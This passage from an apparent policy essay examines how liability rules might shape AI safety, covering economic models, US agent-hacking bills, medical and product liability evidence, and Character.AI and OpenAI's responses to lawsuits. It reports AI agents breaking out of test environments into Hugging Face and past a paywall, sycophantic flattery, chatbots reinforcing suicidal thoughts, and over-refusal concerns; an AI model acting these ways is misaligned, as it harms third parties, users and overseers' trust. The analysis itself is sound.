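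Even without liability, the provider has some reason to invest in safety, because a safer model saves the agencies money and the provider can recover part of the saving through its fees. If it captures a share *φ* of each agency's gain through a flat subscription, and the agencies still do some training themselves, it uses only *φ*^(1/(1−*ρ*)) times the amount of data that would maximise everyone's combined profit. With *φ* and *ρ* both at one half, that is a quarter. The agencies would be better off paying jointly for more safety training, but each negotiates alone.

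The agencies tend to spend more on safety than would maximise combined profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from rivals. Competition can also raise the provider's spending, once the provider does so much safety work that the agencies do none. Underinvestment by the provider is therefore likely in some markets and absent in others.

Tsoy then makes the provider liable as well. This adds *b*ₚ to the accident costs that safety training can reduce and *a*ₚ to those it cannot. Safety spending used to rise and fall with (1 − *a* − *w*)*b*, where *w* is the cost of running the model. It now depends on

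(1 − *a* − *a*ₚ − *w*)(*b* + *b*ₚ).

The second bracket is larger because accidents cost more, which encourages safety work. The first is smaller because the business is less profitable, which leaves less to gain from improving it. Suppose 1 − *a* − *w* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.02, so the product of the two brackets is originally 0.01. If liability adds 0.01 of preventable cost and 0.05 of unpreventable cost, the product rises to 0.0135 and safety spending goes up. If the unpreventable part is 0.2, the product falls to 0.009 and safety spending goes down.

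This is a real argument against charging providers for accidents they cannot prevent, as strict liability would. It is incomplete because the model fixes in advance which accidents are preventable, and so leaves out Weil's point that strict liability rewards developers for inventing new precautions. Lower sales would also mean fewer accidents. But if the extra cost is large enough, the provider may leave the market, as some suppliers to makers of medical implants did.

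In Tsoy's model, dividing existing liability differently, without increasing the total, changes only the fees, because the provider passes its share on to the agencies, as the contract argument predicts. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the division matters a great deal. The results differ mostly because of what the customer knows. Tsoy's agencies know how much safety training the provider has done before they negotiate, while the doctor in De Chiara and colleagues' model has to guess.

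Most companies buying AI today seem closer to the doctor's position, since developers keep much of their training data and methods secret. Customers can still learn from experience; a travel agency that receives complaints every week will soon know whether its chatbot gives bad advice. Tsoy studies frequent, fairly minor errors like these and excludes catastrophic risks. An agency can't use past complaints to judge the chance of a disaster that has never happened, so it is unlikely to pay the provider much to prevent one. For the most serious alignment failures, then, it probably does matter whether the law holds the developer or the deployer liable.

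### Two proposals in Congress

The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would make both AI companies and users liable for hacking by AI agents. Hawley announced on 29 September that companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to people who use agents to commit crimes. The senators have since introduced it, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

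The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal hacking law, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). A deployer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face both if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

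If that account is accurate, the developer's standard is stricter than the phrase "reckless design" suggests. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, whereas "should have known" and "reasonable safeguards" are negligence terms. A developer of a frontier model could hardly deny knowing that the model can hack, so most cases would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. It is sensible to judge the developer on safeguards, since it builds them. The deployer's standard is weaker, because a business that never asks what its agent might do could say that it didn't know.

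Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act focuses on developers and would make it easier for third parties to sue them when their AI agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Contracts between developers and deployers leave these third parties out, and giving them their own claim would create a cost for the two sides to bargain over. The act's benefit to a victim like Hugging Face would depend on whether it covers purely financial losses and how much the victim would still have to prove about the developer's conduct.

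### Paying for what users do

AI investors object that rules like these could make the developer of a general-purpose tool pay for its users' crimes. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, the venture capital firm a16z, which has a financial interest in the outcome, proposes that courts presume users are responsible for what they prompt a model to produce. A victim could overcome the presumption if the developer was clearly at fault, for instance because it designed the product to do wrong. Without this presumption, the firm argues, models would refuse too many requests, which is also Ramakrishnan's worry about strict liability. It adds that developers would be less willing to publish open models, and that start-ups could not afford the lawsuits that large companies can.

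The usual view is that the law should hold liable whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. a16z concedes that this view has some appeal, since a developer can change a model and its users cannot. Users who commit crimes are also often hard to find or unable to pay. De Chiara and colleagues cite a 2005 model by the economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, in which holding only users liable is best if they can pay full damages and buyers can see how much the manufacturer invested in safety. If users can't pay in full, it may be better to make the manufacturer pay the shortfall.

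The objection is strongest when a user manipulates a chatbot into helping with fraud. It is much weaker for the Australian whose agent allegedly broke into his gym's booking software, because he had asked only for a place in a class. He did prompt the agent, though, so a presumption based on prompts might initially place responsibility on him. A better test would be whether the user requested the harmful act or at least knew it was likely.

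The objection is also weaker against a rule that requires only reasonable safeguards, since a developer that had them would not be liable if a determined criminal got past them. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged senators to go further and adopt strict liability for developers, Roll Call reported. A developer could then be liable for crimes that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped, unless Congress made an exception for deliberate misuse.

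## Whether lawsuits have made other industries safer

These proposals all assume that liability will make companies take more care. Economists have tested this in other industries, especially American medicine, because states have changed their malpractice laws many times and hospitals record patient outcomes.

The better studies look for a change in the law that affected some people and not others, and compare the two groups before and after. Comparing injuries with lawsuits directly would be misleading, because a hospital that injures more patients also faces more claims.

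### Hospital injuries after damage caps

Many states cap non-economic damages, the money a court awards for pain and suffering, which makes an injury cheaper for whoever caused it. If liability makes hospitals careful, injuries should rise after a state adopts a cap.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas adopted caps on malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. In an early version of the study, which Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed for the law site Jotwell, the increase was 10 to 15 per cent compared with 26 states that did not adopt caps in that period. The increase was gradual, and deaths did not noticeably rise.

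Some of the extra injuries were of a kind that often leads to lawsuits, such as an object left inside a patient. Others rarely do, such as infections from tubes in large veins, according to Relias Media, which publishes for hospital managers. This makes more sense if hospitals became less careful about safety in general than if doctors were weighing the risk of a lawsuit each time they did something. Black suggests that hospitals may have invested less in safety and that doctors may have attempted riskier procedures. The paper acknowledges that some other change in the five states could explain the whole result. Its data also come from billing records, which miss many injuries.

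### Births

Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, studied US birth certificates from 1989 to 2001 in states that changed their liability laws. They compared births in the same county before and after each change, adjusting for national trends, the state's own trend and the mother's characteristics, such as age and education. Most of the changes applied to every kind of injury lawsuit, and state courts later struck some of them down, so legislators are unlikely to have been reacting to problems in maternity wards.

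Caps on non-economic damages increased preventable complications of childbirth by 6 per cent and caesarean sections by about 5 per cent. Complications that doctors can hardly prevent, such as breech births, did not change, which suggests that doctors' conduct caused the increase in preventable ones. The extra caesareans contradict the common belief that doctors operate because they fear lawsuits. Doctors are paid roughly twice as much for a caesarean as for a normal delivery, so some may have wanted to operate anyway but held back because of the risk of a lawsuit.

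Another reform had the opposite effect. Under joint and several liability, a patient whom several people injured can collect all the damages from any one of them, usually the richest. The reform limited this to defendants who were at least half responsible. Preventable complications then fell by 13 per cent and caesareans by 7 per cent. Currie and MacLeod explain this by writing the doctor's expected liability as

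*λaD* + (1 − *λ*)*bE*.

Here *a* is the chance that the doctor makes an error, and *D* is the expected bill for it. *b* and *E* are the same quantities for the hospital's staff. *λ* measures how closely the doctor's liability follows her own errors. If *λ* is 0.6, a doctor who prevents an error saves only 60 per cent of what the error would have cost. The reform moved *λ* closer to 1.

AI developers and deployers could be in the same position. If each often pays for the other's mistakes, each gains less by preventing its own. But under the reform, a victim may go without compensation when the party mostly at fault has no money.

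Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?*, found no link between birth outcomes and either liability reforms or the price of malpractice insurance. They measured outcomes such as birthweight, premature birth and the Apgar score, a quick rating of a newborn's condition. Their results conflict less with Currie and MacLeod's than they seem to, because Currie and MacLeod also found no effect on Apgar scores. The effects Currie and MacLeod did find were on the mother's labour and what the doctor did during it.

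### Hospitals that some patients cannot sue

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied something much closer to no liability at all. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over negligent care in a military hospital, but their families can, and everyone can sue over care in a civilian hospital. The study takes the difference in care between military and civilian hospitals for service members, then subtracts the same difference for patients who can always sue. The remainder should be the effect of immunity. The closure of several base hospitals provided a second test, because it sent service members to hospitals they could sue.

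By either method, immunity reduced inpatient care by about 5 per cent. Patients who could not sue also had 22 per cent less diagnostic testing, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research. They were no more likely to die or be readmitted, as far as the researchers could measure.

If AI companies respond as these doctors did, liability could produce more testing without safer systems. A developer might run many evaluations mainly to have something to show a jury. The comparison is loose, though, because service members are healthier than most patients, and military doctors, who are more likely to be salaried, may have less to gain from an unnecessary test.

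### Why most studies find no effect

Frakes and Gruber's result is more typical than Zabinski and Black's. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes, Blumenkranz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, some of which appear in more than one row below.

| What the studies measured | Number of studies | No link with liability | Some evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of obstetric care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
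| Deaths of other patients | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety incidents | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Many of these studies could not have settled the question. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020) points out that 21 of the 37 measured liability by the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance. Worse care can raise all three, which could hide any improvement caused by liability.

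Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed more than 100 findings in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* and concluded that caps on non-economic damages reduce claims and treatment without generally harming patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, and hospitals benefit from caps. The review does report the results unfavourable to caps, including a 2012 study that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after caps. Lakdawalla and Seabury also estimate that malpractice liability modestly reduces deaths, and that the lives saved are probably worth more than the liability costs.

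Medicine is a weak test because doctors bear so little of the cost of injuries. Engstrom writes that only around 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims gets nothing. On these figures, about 1.7 per cent of negligent injuries lead to a payment, far below the 60 per cent share that made moderate care worthwhile in the simple model. Insurers make most of these payments, and a doctor's premium seldom depends on her own record. If doctors respond to liability at all, they are probably responding to the stress, lost time and damage to their reputation.

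A large AI company would bear more of the cost if it had to pay claims from its own funds. It also decides how much testing to do, whereas a single doctor has little control over how a hospital runs. Sage and Underhill favour making hospitals liable instead of individual doctors because research mostly attributes medical errors to the organisation rather than to one person's inattention.

Legal standards may also matter more than the size of damages. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found signs that care improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard, while caps on damages made no detectable difference. Courtemanche and Garuccio note that the improvement came in areas where care had been poor. By analogy, a demanding legal standard for testing AI agents would probably do most to change the developers that test least,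 since developers already above the standard would have little reason to do more.

### Products, suppliers and pilots

A manufacturer can respond to liability by making its product safer or by abandoning it. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared US manufacturers in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993). Average liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 per cent, but very high costs reduced it. This gives some support to Weil's argument that liability rewards companies for finding new precautions, though only when liability costs are not very high. A company can also spend more on research without making anything safer.

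Liability can drive companies out of a market, as it did with some suppliers of materials for medical implants. DuPont sold Teflon to Vitek, a small company that used it in jaw implants. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. Suppliers like DuPont earned very little from implants compared with what lawsuits could cost them, and several stopped selling materials to implant makers. In 1998 Congress passed a law that shielded suppliers from most of these claims.

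In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) compared implants with other medical technologies and found that material suppliers' liability sharply reduced innovation in implants. This liability had no significant effect on the suppliers' own patents for polymers, which include Teflon. Implant makers could not easily replace the suppliers, who could sell to other customers instead.

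The developer of a general-purpose AI model is in a similar position to DuPont. If it earns little from hospitals but could face large claims over medical advice, it may stop selling to them. That would prevent some harm but also remove tools that help patients, and it wouldn't make the model better aligned.

Lawsuits over finished products seem to have narrower effects. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), Galasso and Luo followed leading makers of medical devices. After a lawsuit, the sued company and others selling the same type of device introduced fewer new products. Introductions of other types of device did not decline, and the companies' patenting did not slow. The companies apparently kept inventing but became more hesitant about what they launched.

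Liability can also make the people who use a product less careful, because they expect someone else to bear the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Small aircraft provide an unusually good test of this effect. Annual US sales fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, while lawsuits against manufacturers multiplied. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 then freed manufacturers from most claims over planes once they were 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used that age limit to separate the law's effect from other changes in aviation.

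Tabarrok reported in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that ending manufacturers' liability for planes built decades earlier reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6 per cent. Owners flew a little less and avoided some of the riskier kinds of flying. The manufacturers no longer controlled these planes, so the study measures only how owners and pilots behaved, not whether the threat of lawsuits makes a new plane safer. AI developers can change or withdraw a model long after its release, so liability has more opportunity to affect its safety. The result still supports the worry that a deployer will check an AI system less if the developer pays for its mistakes.

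Rubin and Shepherd estimate that reforms limiting liability led to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, not counting road accidents. Lower liability costs may have made medicines and safety equipment cheaper, and people may have taken more care. But one of the reforms they studied was associated with more deaths, and the states differed in many other ways over those two decades, so the total is hard to trust.

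### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue that liability adds little safety for many widely sold products, because customers already avoid products that have hurt people and regulators already set safety standards. Lawsuits are expensive, so they need to add enough extra safety to be worth their cost, and Polinsky and Shavell found little evidence that they add any.

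John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They argued that the few studies behind this conclusion don't provide enough evidence for it, that regulators often miss dangers, and that buyers often don't know enough to punish a careless company. They also think an injured person is entitled to redress from whoever wronged them, whether or not the lawsuit makes anyone safer.

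Much of this dispute depends on facts that differ between AI and ordinary consumer products. No US regulator has to approve a frontier model before release. And the market argument works only if the victims are customers, or if customers at least care about them.

Studies of share prices suggest how much a loss of reputation matters. When news of misconduct breaks, a company's market value falls. Researchers subtract expected fines, damages and other direct costs from that fall and treat the remainder as the loss of reputation, meaning the business that investors expect the company to lose.

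*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, measured the losses of 585 companies that US authorities pursued for false accounts. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar and about $3.08 more. The paper attributes 36 cents of the extra loss to legal penalties and $2.71, about seven and a half times as much, to damaged reputation.

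Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005) that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them, so little of the loss could be attributed to damaged reputation.

This is probably because the two offences harm different people. False accounts deceive investors and lenders, who will demand better terms from the company next time or refuse to deal with it. Pollution mostly harms neighbours, and customers can go on buying the company's products at no risk. A company that expects to lose $2.71 in reputation already has a strong reason to keep honest accounts, so another 36 cents in penalties adds little, whereas for a polluter the penalty is nearly the whole incentive.

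Trout applies the same distinction to AI and expects market pressure to be weakest for catastrophic accidents that injure people outside the market. A developer whose chatbot gives bad advice will lose some users. An accident that harms outsiders can also drive customers away, but only if they see it as a warning about the product they use. OpenAI's customers lost nothing when its agent got into Hugging Face, so they had less reason to leave, though they might still have left if they thought the agent could break into their own systems next.

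Congress made a similar distinction for aircraft. When a plane is too old for its passengers to sue the manufacturer, people it injures on the ground can still sue, according to AVweb's *GARA*.

Nearly all the good evidence on liability and safety concerns customers (patients, people with implants, and aircraft owners). The main exception is research on car accidents, though there is also some on oil wells and pollution. From the 1970s, several places adopted no-fault rules, under which victims claim from insurance instead of suing the driver who hit them. Some researchers found that road deaths then rose markedly in New Zealand and Quebec, but Engstrom reports that others found no effect in US states. Drivers have a reason to protect their own lives whatever the law says, which could explain a small effect. The managers of an AI company don't risk their lives when they release an agent.

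### What carries over to AI

Hospitals injure people often enough for researchers to detect modest changes. The military records include some 38,000 safety incidents in about 2.45 million hospital stays, or roughly 1.5 per cent of stays. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges only a little over 80 incidents. If such incidents fell from 80 a year to 60 after a new liability rule, the drop could easily be chance, even if the incidents were unrelated to one another. Researchers may be able to measure how liability affects common chatbot errors, but they will not learn from accident statistics whether it prevents disasters.

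Harm from AI can be harder to trace than harm from medical care in some ways and easier in others. A patient with a surgical sponge left inside her knows which hospital to blame, while the victim of an AI-assisted fraud may not know whom to sue. But a developer's logs can record everything an agent does, and most operating theatres don't keep such a complete record. An AI company could be easier to hold responsible than a hospital if victims and courts can get the logs.

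Delay is a bigger problem. Currie and MacLeod report that a US malpractice claim took six years on average from injury to settlement. An AI company will have replaced its model several times in six years, so a judgment would concern a product it no longer sells. The threat of a lawsuit can change behaviour sooner. Doctors changed their behaviour soon after the law changed, well before most cases under the new rules could have ended. Developers can also respond faster than hospitals, since they can update a model for all its users at once instead of retraining thousands of staff.

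Even medicine has patchy records of claims. US law requires insurers to report malpractice payments to a national data bank, but *The Association between Patient Safety Indicators and Medical Malpractice Risk* (Black, Wagner and Zabinski, 2017) covers only Florida and Texas because they are the two states with public data on malpractice claims. AI has no equivalent data bank, and a company that settles privately can ask the victim to keep quiet. Without a count of claims and payments, nobody can work out what share of the harm AI companies pay for.

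Better records would not be enough to repeat the hospital studies for AI developers. Those studies could compare states because each hospital treats patients under one state's law, but a developer usually sells the same model everywhere. If New Jersey's chatbot bill became law and made a model safer, people in Ohio would probably get the safer version too, so comparing the two states would make the law look as if it had no effect. Comparing states would work better for deployers such as clinics and local businesses, which operate under one state's law and decide for themselves how closely to check what an AI system does.

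## What AI companies changed after being sued

The direct evidence on AI comes mostly from two companies, Character.AI and OpenAI, whose chatbots allegedly contributed to users' deaths. Both restricted their products after families sued. Neither of the two leading cases had reached a verdict by early December 2026, so the companies were reacting to the prospect of paying and the publicity around the claims.

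### Character.AI

Character.AI let people chat with artificial characters, most of which other users had created. In 2024 its founders and dozens of staff left for Google in a $2.7 billion deal, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Weeks later Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

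When the suit became public in October 2024, Character.AI said it was changing its models to show minors less suggestive content. It also added a clearer disclaimer that the characters were not real people, and a notice for anyone who had been chatting for an hour. In December, days after two more families sued in Texas, it introduced a separate model for teenagers. In March 2025 it began offering parents weekly activity reports.

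The judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed in May 2025, in the ruling that treated the chatbot as a product. On 29 October, Character.AI announced its biggest change, which was to stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November (Bloomberg Law, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*, 2025). Until then, they could chat for at most two hours a day. Particle News reports that the company also introduced age checks and promised to fund an independent AI safety lab.

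Character.AI and Google told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle with Garcia, and Jones reports that the case ended in October. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that same month, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The lawsuits were probably not the main cause. In its own filings, the company described the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

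The bankruptcy led to another dispute over children. The company planned to auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts, and 42 attorneys general opposed the sale (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Jones writes that the states wanted the court to exclude from the sale both sensitive data and the models trained on it. After the auction, the company said that the buyer would get no under-18 accounts or associated data (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Withholding the chats is much cheaper than retraining models that may have learned from them. The buyer would still get the AI models, subject to the court's approval at a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

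### OpenAI

OpenAI had begun changing ChatGPT before the best-known suit against it. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main model, because the update made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. On 4 August it added reminders to take breaks and said it was working on better ways to detect distress. Three days later it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, but soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers, many of whom had complained.

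Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They said OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material but had chosen not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They asked the court to order age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm.

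The same day, OpenAI published a post that promised parental controls and admitted that the model's safety training could become less reliable in long conversations. It released the controls on 29 September, including alerts to parents if a teenager showed signs of acute distress. In October OpenAI said it had retrained its main model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. By its own measurements, answers that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations dropped by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI began estimating users' ages in January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February.

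More claims followed, many of them about adults. In December 2025 the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, alleged that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions about her (Fortune, 2025). At the end of January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped 13 cases so they could share evidence and legal rulings (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over the Adams killing (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

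On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI, mainly for allegedly making unfounded safety claims about its products (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June. OpenAI is still contesting the claims. In a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). On 1 December families in San Francisco who are suing OpenAI over deaths were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold it responsible (KQED, 2026, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

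### How much of this was alignment or oversight

| Kind of change | Character.AI | OpenAI | Alignment or oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered model behaviour | Separate model for teenagers | Retrained responses to distress; retired GPT-4o | Mostly alignment |
| Added monitoring | Activity reports for parents | Distress alerts for parents | Partly oversight |
| Restricted access | Ban on open-ended chats for minors | Age estimates that put minors on a more limited version | Neither |
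| Changed wording or contracts | Disclaimer that characters are not real | Reminders to take breaks | Neither |

The retraining is the clearest case of alignment, because OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to help and the model sometimes failed to in long conversations.

Sycophancy is harder to classify. The states allege that OpenAI used it to keep people talking and make them dependent. If they are right, the model was doing roughly what the company wanted, and the company's aim needed correcting. OpenAI quickly withdrew the April update, which suggests that at least that episode was a mistake. But its decision to bring back GPT-4o shows that some customers would pay for a model others considered too agreeable.

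A parent who receives a weekly report can take away a child's phone but can't correct the model. Distress alerts are closer to oversight because OpenAI has people review them, and those reviewers could learn where the model is going wrong. Character.AI's safety lab might have supported alignment research, but its funder went bankrupt within a year of promising to fund it.

Character.AI also changed its models to save money. Bot Mutiny reports that the company stopped developing its own models and instead adapted open-weight ones, which anyone can download. An outsider who noticed its chatbots behaving differently in 2026 could easily think the company had made them safer when it had only switched models to cut costs.

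### Whether the lawsuits caused the changes

Character.AI announced its ban on chats with minors a year after Garcia sued and less than seven weeks after the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from chatbot companies. California had enacted safeguards for companion chatbots 16 days before the announcement, and senators had introduced a bill to bar AI companions for minors the day before it. Any of these could have prompted the ban. The May ruling made Garcia's case much more threatening, but the company made no comparable change in the next few weeks.

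OpenAI's timing is also ambiguous. A company can't design safeguards in a day, so the work described in its post of 26 August must have started before the Raines filed. Their suit may still have brought the announcement forward or persuaded managers to give the work more staff. The best evidence that the suit had an effect is that the Raines asked for parental controls, among other things, and OpenAI released them within five weeks.

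Companies also made similar changes without facing a comparable suit. In August 2025, after Reuters published Meta's internal chatbot rules and a senator opened an inquiry, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. Publicity was apparently enough to prompt the change, although Meta's lawyers surely knew about the Garcia suit.

Comparing companies that families sued with companies they didn't would miss some of liability's effect, because a company can respond to a suit against its rival. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that some chatbot companies had already begun changing their practices to prepare for possible investigations. Still, the FTC sent its demand to seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, and if those already facing suits changed their products sooner or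 more thoroughly than the others, that would be evidence that lawsuits matter.

Dated internal records would be more informative, since they could show when a project got its budget and what reasons managers gave. Researchers could also study what companies do in the weeks after an unexpected court ruling, if no new law or scandal arrives at the same time. One ruling would be weak evidence, but the nine state suits against OpenAI could produce several on similar claims.

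In one case, a court order had a clear but limited effect. A woman told OpenAI that her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. OpenAI says it suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, and she sued the next day. A judge then ordered the company to keep the account locked until at least 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order covered a single user, and it stopped OpenAI from lifting a suspension already in place before the suit.

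### Safer models or just fewer lawsuits

A company that wants to reduce its legal costs will look for the cheapest way to do it, and this may not be the best way to reduce harm. Suppose a chatbot causes $20 million of harm a year to minors and $30 million to adults. Minors' families win more often, so claims cost the company $15 million for minors and only $5 million for adults. It has two options:

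- An age limit costs $3 million and prevents all the harm to minors.
- Retraining the model costs $10 million and halves the harm to everyone.

The age limit saves the company $15 million in claims, and retraining would save only $10 million, so it chooses the age limit. Once minors are excluded, retraining would still prevent $15 million of harm to adults, which is more than it costs. But it would save the company only $2.5 million in claims, so the company doesn't retrain the model. If adults could recover their full losses, retraining would save the company $15 million in claims, and it would retrain.

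Character.AI's ban fits this pattern fairly well. Its chief executive said at the time that minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so the company could ban them and keep most of its users, and the ban did not protect adults. Child safety advocates praised it, but it also raised doubts about how the company would check ages and about chatbots' wider harms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). OpenAI could not solve its problem by banning minors because many of the people in its cases were adults, including Suzanne Adams's son, who was 56. This may help explain why OpenAI did more to change its model, although it also had far more money and staff.

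Refusals can also be an easy substitute for aligned behavior. A chatbot that ends the conversation whenever someone mentions suicide is unlikely to be accused of encouraging it, but it may cut off a person who was about to accept help. The Raines' request for an automatic cut-off would have pushed OpenAI in this direction. OpenAI mostly chose to keep the conversation going and direct the user to help, which is harder to do well and leaves the company more open to a lawsuit when it fails.

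More hopefully, methods developed for these cases may also reduce larger dangers. The best example comes from OpenAI's admission about long conversations. If safety training weakens over hundreds of messages, it may also weaken when an agent works alone for days, and a technique that fixes the first problem could help with the second. Systems for recording conversations and alerting staff could also be adapted to monitor agents. Age checks have no such use, because whether an agent breaks into a website doesn't depend on the user's age.

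So far there is little sign that these changes have made models much safer in other ways. OpenAI improved ChatGPT's responses to distress in the autumn of 2025, and its agents broke into Hugging Face the following July. The breach might have been worse without the earlier work, but a model can learn to treat suicidal users carefully and still ignore the boundaries of a test environment. Preventing that takes separate training and better containment.

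Newer lawsuits address that problem directly. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's suit includes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, alleging that their agents had attempted or carried out many unauthorised intrusions. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and an agent that got past a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote count data. The groups are asking for a court order rather than damages.

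The cheap substitutes are much less effective against claims like these. The university never agreed to OpenAI's terms or saw a disclaimer, and an age limit would not have protected it. A developer can avoid such claims only by making its agents behave better, containing them more securely or running fewer of them. Liability for harm to strangers may therefore do more for alignment than liability to users, if courts let strangers sue.

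## Punishing the company or the people who run it

When a stranger wins a claim, the company pays the damages, but individuals inside it chose the release date, the testing budget and the design of the sandbox. Whether the damages change their choices depends on how the company pays them, how long they stay and what they know. The law can also punish them directly, with fines, bans from the industry or prison.

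### Where a fine lands

Shareholders bear most of a company's fine, because it reduces the value of their shares, and few of them had any say in the decision behind it. If the fine is large enough, employees may lose their jobs and customers may pay more. The law professor John Coffee raised this objection in 1981. He also pointed out that the less likely a company is to get caught, the larger the fine needed to deter it, until the company can't pay it. Suppose skipping a safety test saves $20 million, with a 5 per cent chance that the authorities find out. The fine would have to exceed $400 million for skipping the test to lose money on average, and a company worth $300 million can't pay that much. Doubling the chance of detection would halve the necessary fine to $200 million, which the company could pay.

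A company that can afford the fine may still not give its managers a reason to avoid it. Arlen and Kraakman (*Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, 1997) point out that companies often reward short-run profits, and that a manager may have retired or changed jobs before the authorities discover what she did.

Suppose a manager gets a $200,000 bonus for releasing a model on schedule, which she can do only by skipping the last round of tests. Skipping them earns the company $3 million but adds a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would cost it $100 million. On average the company loses $2 million, so it would rather she ran the tests. If it only takes back the bonus after an accident, she keeps the money 95 times out of 100 and loses just $10,000 on average. She would have to lose $4 million after an accident to cancel out the bonus. The company could much more easily stop paying bonuses for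 speed, or require a second person's approval.

Some evidence suggests that pay matters in this way. Arlen and Kraakman cite studies in which certain corporate crimes were more common where pay depended on short-run profits. They also cite a working paper in which Cindy Alexander and Mark Cohen found that publicly held companies were more likely to commit crimes when their managers owned less of the company. A founder who owns a tenth of an AI company bears about a tenth of any fine, so corporate liability should influence her more than it influences a salaried product manager.

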